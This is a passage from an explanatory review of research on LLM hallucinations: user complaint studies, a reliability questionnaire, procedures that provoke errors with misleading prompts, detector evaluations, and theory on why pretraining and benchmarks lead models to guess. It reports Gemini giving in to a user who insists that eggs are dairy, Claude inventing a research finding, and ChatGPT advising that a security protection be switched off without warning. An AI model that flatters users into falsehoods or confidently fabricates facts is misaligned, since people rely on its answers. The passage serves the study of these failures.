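*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked at a wider range of problems. The researchers collected top-ranking posts and their comments from 51 Reddit forums, covering ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen from November 2022 to June 2025. After filtering, 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments remained. GPT-4.1-mini extracted each reported risk and assigned it to one of seven categories from NIST's risk management framework. Its category matched the researchers' choice in 87% of 200 test entries.

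The category "Valid and Reliable" accounts for 58.39% of the reported risks, by far the largest share. It includes invented facts and sources, such as citations to nonexistent articles in testimony for a court case, but also inconsistent performance and failures to understand a request. One Claude user reasonably complained of having to supply so much context that doing the task without help might have been easier, but that complaint doesn't involve false statements.

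Some false output also falls outside the category. One user found that Gemini eventually agrees that eggs are a dairy product if the user insists. Li and colleagues place this under security, as a case of manipulation by the user. Another user reported that ChatGPT had suggested switching off a browser security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger, which Li and colleagues place under safety. The share of complaints about hallucination could therefore be higher or lower than 58.39%.

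Li and colleagues suggest that users mostly report problems they notice immediately in daily use. This would explain why privacy makes up only 3.85% of the reported risks and explainability 1.23%, even though researchers have given both a great deal of attention. Among false outputs, users probably also report absurd answers more often than plausible wrong figures, because absurd answers are easier to notice.

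A complaint can also be mistaken. Li and colleagues illustrate "overconfident outputs" with a user who accused Gemini of being "110% sure" of a contested claim about racism in the West. The user objected to Gemini's tone and political judgement, but the complaint doesn't establish that Gemini said anything false. The app-review annotators could decide whether a reviewer described a hallucination, but they could seldom check whether the reviewer was right, because a typical review contains neither the full question nor the full answer.

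### Errors that readers accept

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and the summary stated that poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that the paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and did not measure memory. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication. Illingworth caught the invented finding only because the paper was the author's own. The precise figure would have made the claim look checked to any other reader.

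People don't report errors they fail to notice, so researchers have to plant errors or choose questions that the AI gets wrong. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro did this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, as reported in PCW Plus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who had the AI's advice gave correct answers a third as often as those without it, yet were more than twice as confident. People have little basis for answering such questions and the AI often gets them wrong, so the result can't be extended to everyday questions. But it does show that a wrong answer can make readers more confident, in which case they have no reason to complain.

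In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They think this is because a conversational style weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and judgement. A verification website made participants more sceptical. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on what appears to be the same experiment, says that 477 adults took part and that the false advice concerned health. Only about half of the participants used the fact check.

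Users who check answers also differ systematically from those who don't. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some people always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, and that the decision depended on the user's characteristics. A warm tone made participants more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Complaints therefore come disproportionately from people who check, and a friendlier chatbot might receive fewer of them without being more accurate.

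### A questionnaire for perceived reliability

Reviews and forum posts come only from people who choose to write them, while a questionnaire collects an answer from every participant, including the satisfied ones. Müller and colleagues designed the System Hallucination Scale for this purpose. They modeled it on the System Usability Scale, a widely used ten-item questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Their scale has one positive and one negative item for each of five dimensions. The last column gives the average scores from their validation study.

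| Dimension | Positive item | Negative item | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was factually reliable | The model often produced false or fabricated information | 0.34 |
| Source reliability | Sources were easy to find and verify | The model often omitted or invented sources | 0.18 |
| Logical coherence | The reasoning was structured and supported by facts | The reasoning had unfounded or illogical steps | 0.31 |
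| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | The model presented false information confidently and misleadingly | 0.09 |
| Responsiveness to guidance | The user could prompt more accurate answers | The model ignored instructions and kept producing false information | 0.29 |

Users rate each item from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If p is the rating of the positive item and n the rating of the negative one, the dimension's score is

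s = (p − n) / 4

The score runs from −1 to +1, and a higher score means higher perceived reliability. Someone who agrees that the response was reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that false information was frequent (−2) gives factual accuracy a score of 0.75. The overall score, which averages the five dimensions, was 0.24 in the study.

To validate the scale, 47 student experimenters guided 193 adults with no professional experience of AI development. Each participant tried two of five chatbots for 15 minutes each and rated both, which produced 386 completed questionnaires. Participants wrote their own questions, including at least three per session whose answers they knew or could easily check and at least three traps with a false premise. One trap was a request for the career of a fictional chemist named Alistair Finch, with three quotations from peer-reviewed articles criticising his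 work.

Participants' answers were consistent across the items. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.87, and researchers usually regard 0.80 as good. The questionnaire took about four minutes, and 87.2% of the experimenters reported that participants understood the items. These results show that people can answer the questions coherently, but Müller and colleagues state plainly that they don't show whether the answers track real errors.

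In 43.8% of the evaluations, the participant agreed that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in only 22.8% did the participant agree that it had frequently produced false information. Müller and colleagues conclude that participants saw the chatbot's weakness more in its presentation and sources than in its accuracy.

The wording of the items may have affected the deceptiveness score, though. The item "False information was easy to recognise" assumes that the participant found some. A person who noticed no errors has no obvious way to answer, and disagreeing would lower the score even if every response had been correct. This would also help explain why participants answered this pair of items less consistently than the pair on logical coherence.

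### The reader's judgement and the facts

Müller and colleagues also object that symptom-based labels ignore how the reader responds to a text. In their example, a hedged, unsupported claim that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the reader acts on, although only the second does harm.

Whether readers notice an error affects how much harm it does. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot's errors will reach patients needs to know which errors the staff catch. But the reader's judgement can't replace the label, because a reader who is misled may score a wrong answer highly. GPT-5 expanded PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". A member of the Production Guild of Great Britain would recognise the mistake and could give factual accuracy the lowest score, −1. Someone who had never heard of the guild might find the answer convincing and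 give it +1.

Such cases were less likely in the validation study than they are in ordinary use. Participants wrote trick questions whose premises they knew to be false, asked about subjects they knew, and had an experimenter there to help, so they were unusually well placed to notice errors. Müller and colleagues describe the study as a stress test and expect higher scores in ordinary use. Scores would rise there partly because chatbots would face fewer trick questions, but also because users would miss more of the errors. The scale cannot separate these two effects, so higher scores would not necessarily mean fewer errors.

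Müller and colleagues propose a study in which participants would rate at least 200 recorded conversations and experts would check the individual statements in them. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the users' scores and the share of correct statements. They also predict that users will overrate systems whose errors sound confident. If the correlation is below 0.20, they would rename or restructure the scale.

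The scale also matches spontaneous complaints less closely than they suggest. They say its items on invented sources, confident falsehood and resistance to correction match one to one the categories that users produce in app reviews. Massenon and colleagues' types include fabrication, which covers invented sources, but none of the types covers confident falsehood or ignoring a correction. The scale, in turn, has no items on loops, persona or malformed images.

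### From a complaint to a rate or a cause

Popularity and ratings are no better as measures of accuracy. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) covers 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, 91% of which had no user rating. Of the 573 with a rating, 536 averaged four stars or more. Among the 1,000 most-used chatbots, usage and reviews were almost uncorrelated with automated scores for accuracy and consistency, with all correlations between about −0.04 and 0.07.

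This comparison is limited because Ogundoyin and colleagues tested each chatbot on a clinical scenario by asking the same question five times. One question is weak evidence of how good a medical chatbot is, and a noisy measure pushes any correlation towards zero. Users may have noticed errors on other questions. But a patient would still learn very little from star ratings when choosing a chatbot, since nearly all the rated chatbots have four or more stars.

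Complaints are even less informative about causes. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 58 students described their experiences in 152 coded comments. Students blamed the prompt, for example for being too long or too vague, in only 4% of the comments. They might be right, but they saw only their own question and the answer. Someone who complains in an app review about a wrong opening time has the same limited view. The model may have invented the time or copied it from an outdated page that a search tool retrieved. Massenon and colleagues point out that an error reported in an app with a search component may come from retrieval, and that the public often doesn't know which model an app uses.

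Complaints provide a list of failures that annoyed or harmed users enough for them to write about, including some that research definitions leave out. A developer can turn each one into a test question. Massenon and colleagues suggest in-app reporting tools that attach each complaint to the conversation it concerns. The developer can then check whether the user was right and ask the model the same question again.

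## Asking the same question again

In behavioural tests, researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly, often in different words, to find out whether it lacks a fact or has the fact but fails to use it. Two research groups have based classifications on such tests, but they disagree about how many correct answers show that a model knows a fact.

### The WACK procedure

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, write HK− for a hallucination that occurs because the model lacks the needed knowledge, and HK+ for one that occurs although the model has it. Their procedure, WACK ("wrong answers despite having correct knowledge"), labels each question separately for each model:

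1. The researchers show the model three solved examples and the question, and collect six short answers. One is greedy, which means that the software always picks the most probable next token. The other five are random samples at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that allows some variation but favours likely tokens.
2. If none of the six contains the reference answer, the question gets the label HK−.
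3. If all six contain it, the question counts as known. The researchers leave out every question with one to five correct answers.
4. They ask each known question again under an altered prompt and take the greedy answer. If it is wrong, the label is HK+.

They tried four kinds of altered prompt on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, three small open models with about 7, 8 and 9 billion weights. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The last two columns give the share of known questions that led to HK+ errors, as a range across the three models.

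| Setting | What comes before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | An instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | A plea for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | A story, with spelling mistakes, about a weak student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | Three questions with wrong answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

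The range is therefore 4% to 24%. Wrong examples do the most damage, but even a request for accuracy can change a correct answer. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The instruction may not be the only reason, because the milder settings also had one solved example instead of the three in the first test.

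### Known questions and the omitted middle

These percentages are shares of the questions a model could answer, so they don't measure what share of its errors are HK+. We can make a rough estimate of that share from the published counts. For Llama on TriviaQA, 7,356 questions were HK− and 842 became HK+ under the Truthful setting, so HK+ makes up about a tenth of the labelled errors. On Natural Questions it is about a twentieth. These small models gave most of their wrong answers to questions they never answered correctly in the first test.

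The estimate leaves out the middle group, the questions that the model answered correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once under the same prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same research group, puts the middle group at 3.4% to 5.3% of all questions and sets it aside as small. But it is small only compared with the two extremes. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, it contains more questions than the HK+ group under the Truthful setting. For Gemma on Natural Questions, the middle group has 1,220 questions and the HK+ group has 651. Some of the correct answers in the middle group were probably lucky, but many of its questions must be cases of knowledge used unreliably, which is what the researchers set out to study.

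An HK+ label also applies to a combination of model, question and prompt, not to the question alone. Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer. Of the questions that produced an HK+ error in at least one model, only 10% to 36% did so in both, so a list of "hard" questions from one model is a poor guide to another.

### Do the labels predict anything?

If the two labels reflect different problems, the errors should respond to different remedies. Simhi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for answers "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". They tested it on 500 questions of each type for every model, dataset and setting. The added sentence corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors but only 0.8% to 3.2% of HK− errors.

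A second wording produced a similar gap, with 8% to 26% of HK+ errors disappearing, compared with at most 3.4% of HK− errors. The size of the benefit was less stable. The highest figures under the first wording came from Mistral's snowballing errors, about half of which disappeared, compared with fewer than a fifth under the second wording.

This is useful to developers because it means that asking the model to be accurate is almost pointless after six failed attempts. It is weaker evidence about causes. The selection guarantees that every HK+ question has six correct answers under another prompt and every HK− question has none, so almost any new prompt should do better on the HK+ questions. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a good control, to show how much of the benefit comes from the request for accuracy and how much from changing the prompt at all.

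In HACK, Simhi and colleagues tried a different check, called steering. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers that its network computes while processing text) over wrong answers and over correct ones, and added the difference to the activations while the model answered new questions:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the original activation, F and H are the average activations for factual and hallucinated answers, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers reason that the adjustment contains no facts, so it can help only where the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. This difference supports the labels. But by the same reasoning, some of the facts labeled as missing were in the weights, unless the model produced the corrected HK− answers by chance.

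The two types also differ partly in the network's internal activations. Simhi and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations at the end of each answer to distinguish correct answers, HK+ errors and HK− errors. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifiers reached 60% to 70% accuracy for snowballing prompts and about 50% for the milder ones. This separation is real but modest, and it need not reflect the cause of the error. HK− questions may concern more obscure subjects, so a classifier could succeed by detecting obscurity.

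### Errors with high certainty

Some detectors assume that a model is uncertain when it is wrong, so they flag answers to which it assigns low probability. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for HK+ errors that break this assumption. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers in a set with equal numbers of each, then counted the errors on the "certain" side.

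Between 10% and 40% of the HK+ errors counted as certain. With more natural prompts, the later HACK study found 9% to 43%. The threshold for "certain" can be low, though. In one of the main examples, it was a probability of 0.5 for Mistral, so an error could count as certain when the model gave its first token little more than an even chance. The result for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral is more worrying, because about a fifth of its HK+ errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version.

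Confident errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the Alice-Bob prompt with one in which a child asks for help with a school project. Of the questions that led to a confident error under either prompt, 7% to 36% did so under both, compared with 2% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. But most confident errors appeared under only one prompt, so a small change of context usually removed the error or at least the model's confidence in it.

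Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low will miss high-certainty errors almost by definition. In HACK, prompts that encouraged the model to reflect did even worse on these errors. Classifiers trained on internal activations did best, and extra training on high-certainty errors improved them slightly.

In these studies, "certainty" is a number computed from the model's probabilities, which readers never see. An answer can be worded without any doubt even when the model assigns it a probability of 0.2. Kim and colleagues instead call an error "confident" if its wording expresses no doubt.

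### An audit of 91 papers

Kim and colleagues began their study by checking what other researchers had measured. They read all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and recorded how each defined the word:

| Definition | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible factual error | 32 | 35% |
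| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
| Output inconsistent with itself | 4 | 4% |

Only 23% of the papers both used one of the two factual definitions and treated hallucination as distinct from uncertainty. Yet when the researchers surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, though only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen of the 24 chose the availability of knowledge as an important dimension for classifying hallucinations, three-quarters chose the cause of the error, and few chose the type of task.

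The audit also found that researchers often conclude that a model needs outside information without first trying another wording. Among the papers that passed the earlier filters on definition and uncertainty, Kim and colleagues found that about ten out of fourteen did not test rephrasing. Their detailed table gives a higher proportion, 41 of the 48 papers listed as needing new knowledge at least in part. That figure overstates the problem because the list includes benchmarks and annotation projects that were not meant to repair anything, and papers were counted as "not tested" even when the question did not apply.

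### The rules for three labels

Kim and colleagues classify a question by asking it under many conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase that adds no hints, an instruction about the form of the answer, and a setting for how the software picks tokens. The full grid of 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings has 450 conditions. Let c₀ be the original prompt and r(c) the model's response under condition c. The function "correct" is 1 for a correct response, and "unc" is 1 for one that expresses uncertainty. ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every".

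| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| No hallucination | correct(r(c₀)) = 1 |
| Semantic illusion | correct(r(c₀)) = 0, and ∃c: correct(r(c)) = 1 |
| Expressed uncertainty | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0, and ∃c: unc(r(c)) = 1 |
| Confabulation | ∀c: correct(r(c)) = 0 and unc(r(c)) = 0 |

One correct response outweighs any number of wrong ones, and one "I don't know" outweighs any number of falsehoods stated as fact. A question counts as a confabulation only if neither response ever appears. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a different sense. Testing more conditions can move a question out of the confabulation group but never into it, so the researchers treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach.

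Because the label describes a question rather than a single response, it can conflict with the researchers' definition of hallucination as a confident error. Suppose the model first replies "I don't know" and later answers a paraphrase correctly. Under the rules, this is a semantic illusion and therefore a hallucination, even though the model told the user it did not know. Conversely, suppose the model states a falsehood to the user, admits doubt only under a different instruction, and does not produce the correct answer under any condition. The label is then expressed uncertainty, which does not count as a hallucination.

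### Why ten paraphrases

Running 450 combinations for every question takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature answers. Labels from about ten paraphrases agreed with those from the full set of 30 at κ ≈ 0.8. Changing the token-selection settings also made little difference to the labels, which agreed 85% of the time even though Llama's responses matched word for word only 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues advise others to plot how the labels settle as paraphrases are added to their own data.

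Agreement of this kind still allows for a fair number of missed illusions. If a model answers a share ρ of paraphrases correctly, and the results are independent, the chance that k paraphrases include at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

For the typical semantic illusion, ρ was only 0.17 in Gemma and 0.13 in Llama. Ten paraphrases would then reveal the correct answer about 84% of the time for Gemma and 75% for Llama. The other quarter or so of typical Llama illusions would look like confabulations. With 30 paraphrases, nearly all the illusions would be identified.

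A paraphrase might also give the answer away. To check this, the researchers compared the probability of the correct answer A after a paraphrase V with its probability after the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The values centred near zero for both illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases did not generally contain hints. But one correct answer is enough to change the label, and the paraphrase that produced that answer could contain a hint even when the average is near zero.

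### One question under both schemes

Suppose that an invented theatre, the Kellin, opened in October, and that a researcher asks a model, "In which month did the Kellin Theatre open?" The model answers "May". The researcher then tries ten rephrasings:

| Rephrasing | Answer |
|---|---|
| What month did the Kellin Theatre open? | May |
| The Kellin Theatre opened in which month? | May |
| When did the Kellin Theatre open? Name the month. | March |
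| Name the month in which the Kellin Theatre opened. | May |
| The Kellin Theatre had its opening in what month? | May |
| The opening of the Kellin Theatre took place in what month? | **October** |
| In what month did the Kellin Theatre first open its doors? | May |
| What was the opening month of the Kellin Theatre? | May |
| Which month saw the Kellin Theatre open? | March |
| State the month of the Kellin Theatre's opening. | May |

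Kim and colleagues' rules classify this error as a semantic illusion, because one rephrasing produced the correct month. WACK instead starts with six answers to the original wording. If five are May and one is March, the label is HK−, for missing knowledge, which is the opposite diagnosis.

A single different answer can change how a question is handled. If the sixth rephrasing had produced "August", the question would be classified as a confabulation, and if it had produced "I don't know", as expressed uncertainty. WACK would still label it HK− in either case. But if just one of the six answers to the original wording had been "October", WACK would have dropped the question.

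Suppose all six answers had been "October". The question would count as known, and the researcher could use the ten rephrasings as altered prompts. An answer of "May" to any of them would be an HK+ error. Kim and colleagues would record no hallucination, because the original answer was correct. But if a user had typed the failing version first, the same model would have produced a semantic illusion about the same fact.

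The correct month in the table may have been luck. A model that picked months at random would name October at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or 58%, so Kim and colleagues' rule would classify it as having accessible knowledge more often than not. WACK is very unlikely to make this mistake, because the chance of six correct guesses is about one in three million. It would label the random guesser HK− 59% of the time and exclude the question in nearly all other cases. Luck matters much less under either scheme when a question has thousands of possible answers, as with surnames.

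A drawback of WACK's strictness is that most of what Kim and colleagues call accessible knowledge never enters its HK+ group. A typical semantic illusion in Llama has a 13% chance of a correct answer. If the same chance applied to each of the six initial answers, WACK would label the illusion HK− about 43% of the time, leave it out about 57% of the time, and almost never treat it as known. These figures are approximate because the greedy answer and the samples are not really independent.

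A tester would do better to report the number of correct answers beside the number expected from guessing. A random guesser would get the month right about once in ten answers, whereas six correct answers in ten would be strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but uses it unreliably.

### An invitation to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled their questions twice, using ten paraphrases. The first time, they asked the model only for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction that allowed it to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

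| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the invitation added |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

One extra instruction removed almost nine-tenths of the confabulations. Most of these questions became cases of expressed uncertainty, so the models could signal doubt about facts they had otherwise stated without qualification. The small rise in semantic illusions is understandable, because an extra instruction gives the model another chance to be right.

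The result suggests that giving the model permission to decline in the prompt is an easy precaution. But the table does not show how well this works in practice. A question moves to "expressed uncertainty" if the model admits doubt even once, however often it still states a falsehood under the same instruction. The table also leaves out questions that the model first answered correctly, so it cannot show how many good answers would be lost by adding the instruction.

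### Fourteen methods, sorted by error

The main use of the labels is to find out which errors existing methods catch. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each method's developers to run the experiments. Each method received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels.

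Correction worked far better for semantic illusions than for confabulations. Methods that change how the model generates an answer, or check it afterwards, corrected almost no confabulations. Methods that add outside information corrected about 20% of them. The following figures are average scores for the seven detectors that rely on uncertainty estimates. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood of hallucination.

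| Measure | Invitation to decline | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score | no | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| | yes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Cases missed | no | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| | yes | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Cases corrected | no | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| | yes | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The gap in correction is the firmest result, though it may reflect how the errors were selected. A confabulation is defined as an error that no prompt has corrected. If a model has failed a question under hundreds of conditions, other methods that depend on the same model's knowledge will probably fail on it too. The researchers reply that the methods never saw the prompts used for labelling, which rules out a leak but not this selection effect. The low success of outside information is harder to explain by selection. The likely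 reason is that the added text often lacked the needed fact, and the researchers recommend checking for that.

The detection results are less certain. The share of cases missed varied widely across the seven methods, with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 percentage points. The finding that detectors miss half of the remaining confabulations is also based on a small group, since only 4% of questions were still labeled confabulations after the invitation.

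Kim and colleagues count the high scores in the last column as failures and conclude from them that many "hallucination detectors" mostly detect expressed uncertainty. That conclusion seems too strong. The detectors judged the model's response to the original question, while the label depends on all the conditions together. For many questions in the last column, the model may have stated a falsehood to the user without hedging and expressed doubt only under the new instruction. A detector that flags such a falsehood is correct. Scoring each response by its own wording would settle whether the conclusion holds.

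Among the signals that the detectors use, verbal ones, such as hedging in the answer, worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations. This makes sense, because a falsehood stated flatly contains no verbal cue to detect. Signals from the model's internal states were the best of the uncertainty signals for detecting confabulations, and methods that compare the meaning of several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. But each group had only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups, so the ranking could easily change with a different selection of methods.

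### Short questions, small models and facts that never surface

Both schemes need questions with one short, checkable answer. WACK accepts only reference answers of up to five tokens and looks for an exact match, so it can label a correct answer a hallucination when the wording differs, as it often does with models trained for chat. It is unclear how often this happens. HACK reports a manual check of 40 supposed errors, one of which was essentially correct. In the earlier study of high-certainty errors, deliberately strict filters against synonyms, refusals and similar cases removed between 10% and 45% of the examples. Neither procedure applies directly to a two-page summary with thirty claims, some of which depend on others.

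The researchers labelled models with 7 to 27 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. Larger models probably store more facts, and developers may have trained them to decline more often, so their percentages could be higher or lower. Simhi and colleagues also provoked the HK+ errors on purpose, which they call the main limitation of their work because errors in ordinary use may have other triggers.

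Simhi and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to generate it. So an error classified as HK− or confabulation, like repeated wrong answers to the PGGB question, may mean either that the model lacks the fact or that no tested prompt brings it out.

### Blaming the prompt or the model

A third approach varies the model as well as the prompt. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, tested five open models with five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a question with solved examples, a detailed instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a vague or misleading question. Vague prompts led to hallucinations in 38.3% of responses, and step-by-step prompts in 18.1%.

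They define a model's prompt sensitivity as the average distance between its hallucination rate under each prompt, Hᵢ, and its average rate across all n prompts, H̄:

PS = (|H₁ − H̄| + … + |Hₙ − H̄|) / n

Model variability is the same calculation made across models with the prompt held constant. High prompt sensitivity is supposed to mean that the prompt causes the hallucinations, and high model variability that the model does. The cut-offs for "high" are the medians of the five models, 0.079 and 0.057.

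| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

The study labels Mistral "mixed-origin", but under its own rules that category requires two high scores. Both of Mistral's scores are below the cut-offs, so it should be "unclassified". Because the cut-offs are medians, some models will count as highly sensitive to prompts even if all five are almost identical, and adding a sixth model could change the category of the others. The model variability score also ignores whether a model hallucinates more or less than the others. DeepSeek had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the five, so its high score may partly reflect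 that it made fewer errors.

The scores describe whole models. A developer can use them to judge that better prompts are likely to help LLaMA 2 more than DeepSeek, but not to find out why a particular answer was wrong, which both WACK and the rules from Kim and colleagues are meant to explain. The prompts also differ in both wording and content. One misleading example asks about the Swiss capital, "which I think is Geneva". A model that accepts this has followed a false hint, and Kim and colleagues would not allow such a prompt as a paraphrase.

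When Anh-Hoang and colleagues do discuss single errors, their reasoning is inconsistent. They propose that if an error disappears under a clearer prompt, it came from the original prompt. Yet they attribute one error, DeepSeek's statement that Pluto is the largest planet, to the model, even though adding a few solved examples to the prompt produced the correct answer that Pluto is a dwarf planet. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, the Pluto error would be a semantic illusion if the examples contained no hint.

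## What theory says about why models guess

Kalai and colleagues use the training process to work out which errors to expect from a model. They argue that pretraining leads a model to generate falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Developers then try to remove these errors, they argue, but mostly compare models on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores better.

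### From writing text to judging it

A pretrained model rarely misspells a word, but it may complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a false date. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to avoid misspellings it has never seen. It can't learn to avoid false birthdays this way, because no pattern distinguishes them from true ones.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating the writing of text to an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from true training text and half are random picks from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. The tester looks up the probability that the model assigns to each statement and counts the statement as "valid" if the probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

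error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and δ measures miscalibration, which is explained below. The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging a statement:

1. The model rates a falsehood above the threshold. It then generates that falsehood with a probability of more than 1/|E|, while the falsehood makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgement rate.
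2. The model rates true statements below the threshold. Suppose these make up a share b of the training text, which adds b/2 to the misjudgement rate. A calibrated model also generates low-rated statements with a total probability of b. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be false.

A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Of the 365 possible dates, one is true, and a model that has never seen the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as invalid. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so the misjudgement rate is 50%. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

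### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes error-free training data, which makes the result stronger because Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors from models trained on real text. The bound is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a true/false question, the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is 1, so the bound is uninformative. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions.

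Calibration is the theorem's most important assumption. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version, in which the total probability that the model gives to its high-rated statements should match their share of the training text. The difference between the two is δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the totals differed, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by the same researchers, reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

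A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't limit how low the error rate can be. The result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained. The chatbots people use have also been post-trained, which can lower their error rate below the bound but make them less calibrated.

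### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model gets arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't contain that person's birthday. So if we drew another statement from the same source, there would be about a 20% chance that it concerned a birthday the model had never seen. A calibrated model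 states dates for such people as often as the training text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

The predicted errors therefore fall on birthdays the model has never seen. The birthdays seen once serve only to estimate how many it hasn't seen. In the supplement to their article, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, and guesses the rest. Its error rate is only about 20%, so nobody could prove a much higher bound. A real network may also forget or confuse facts it has seen, which would add errors.

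The full bound subtracts some corrections from the share of facts seen once, s:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

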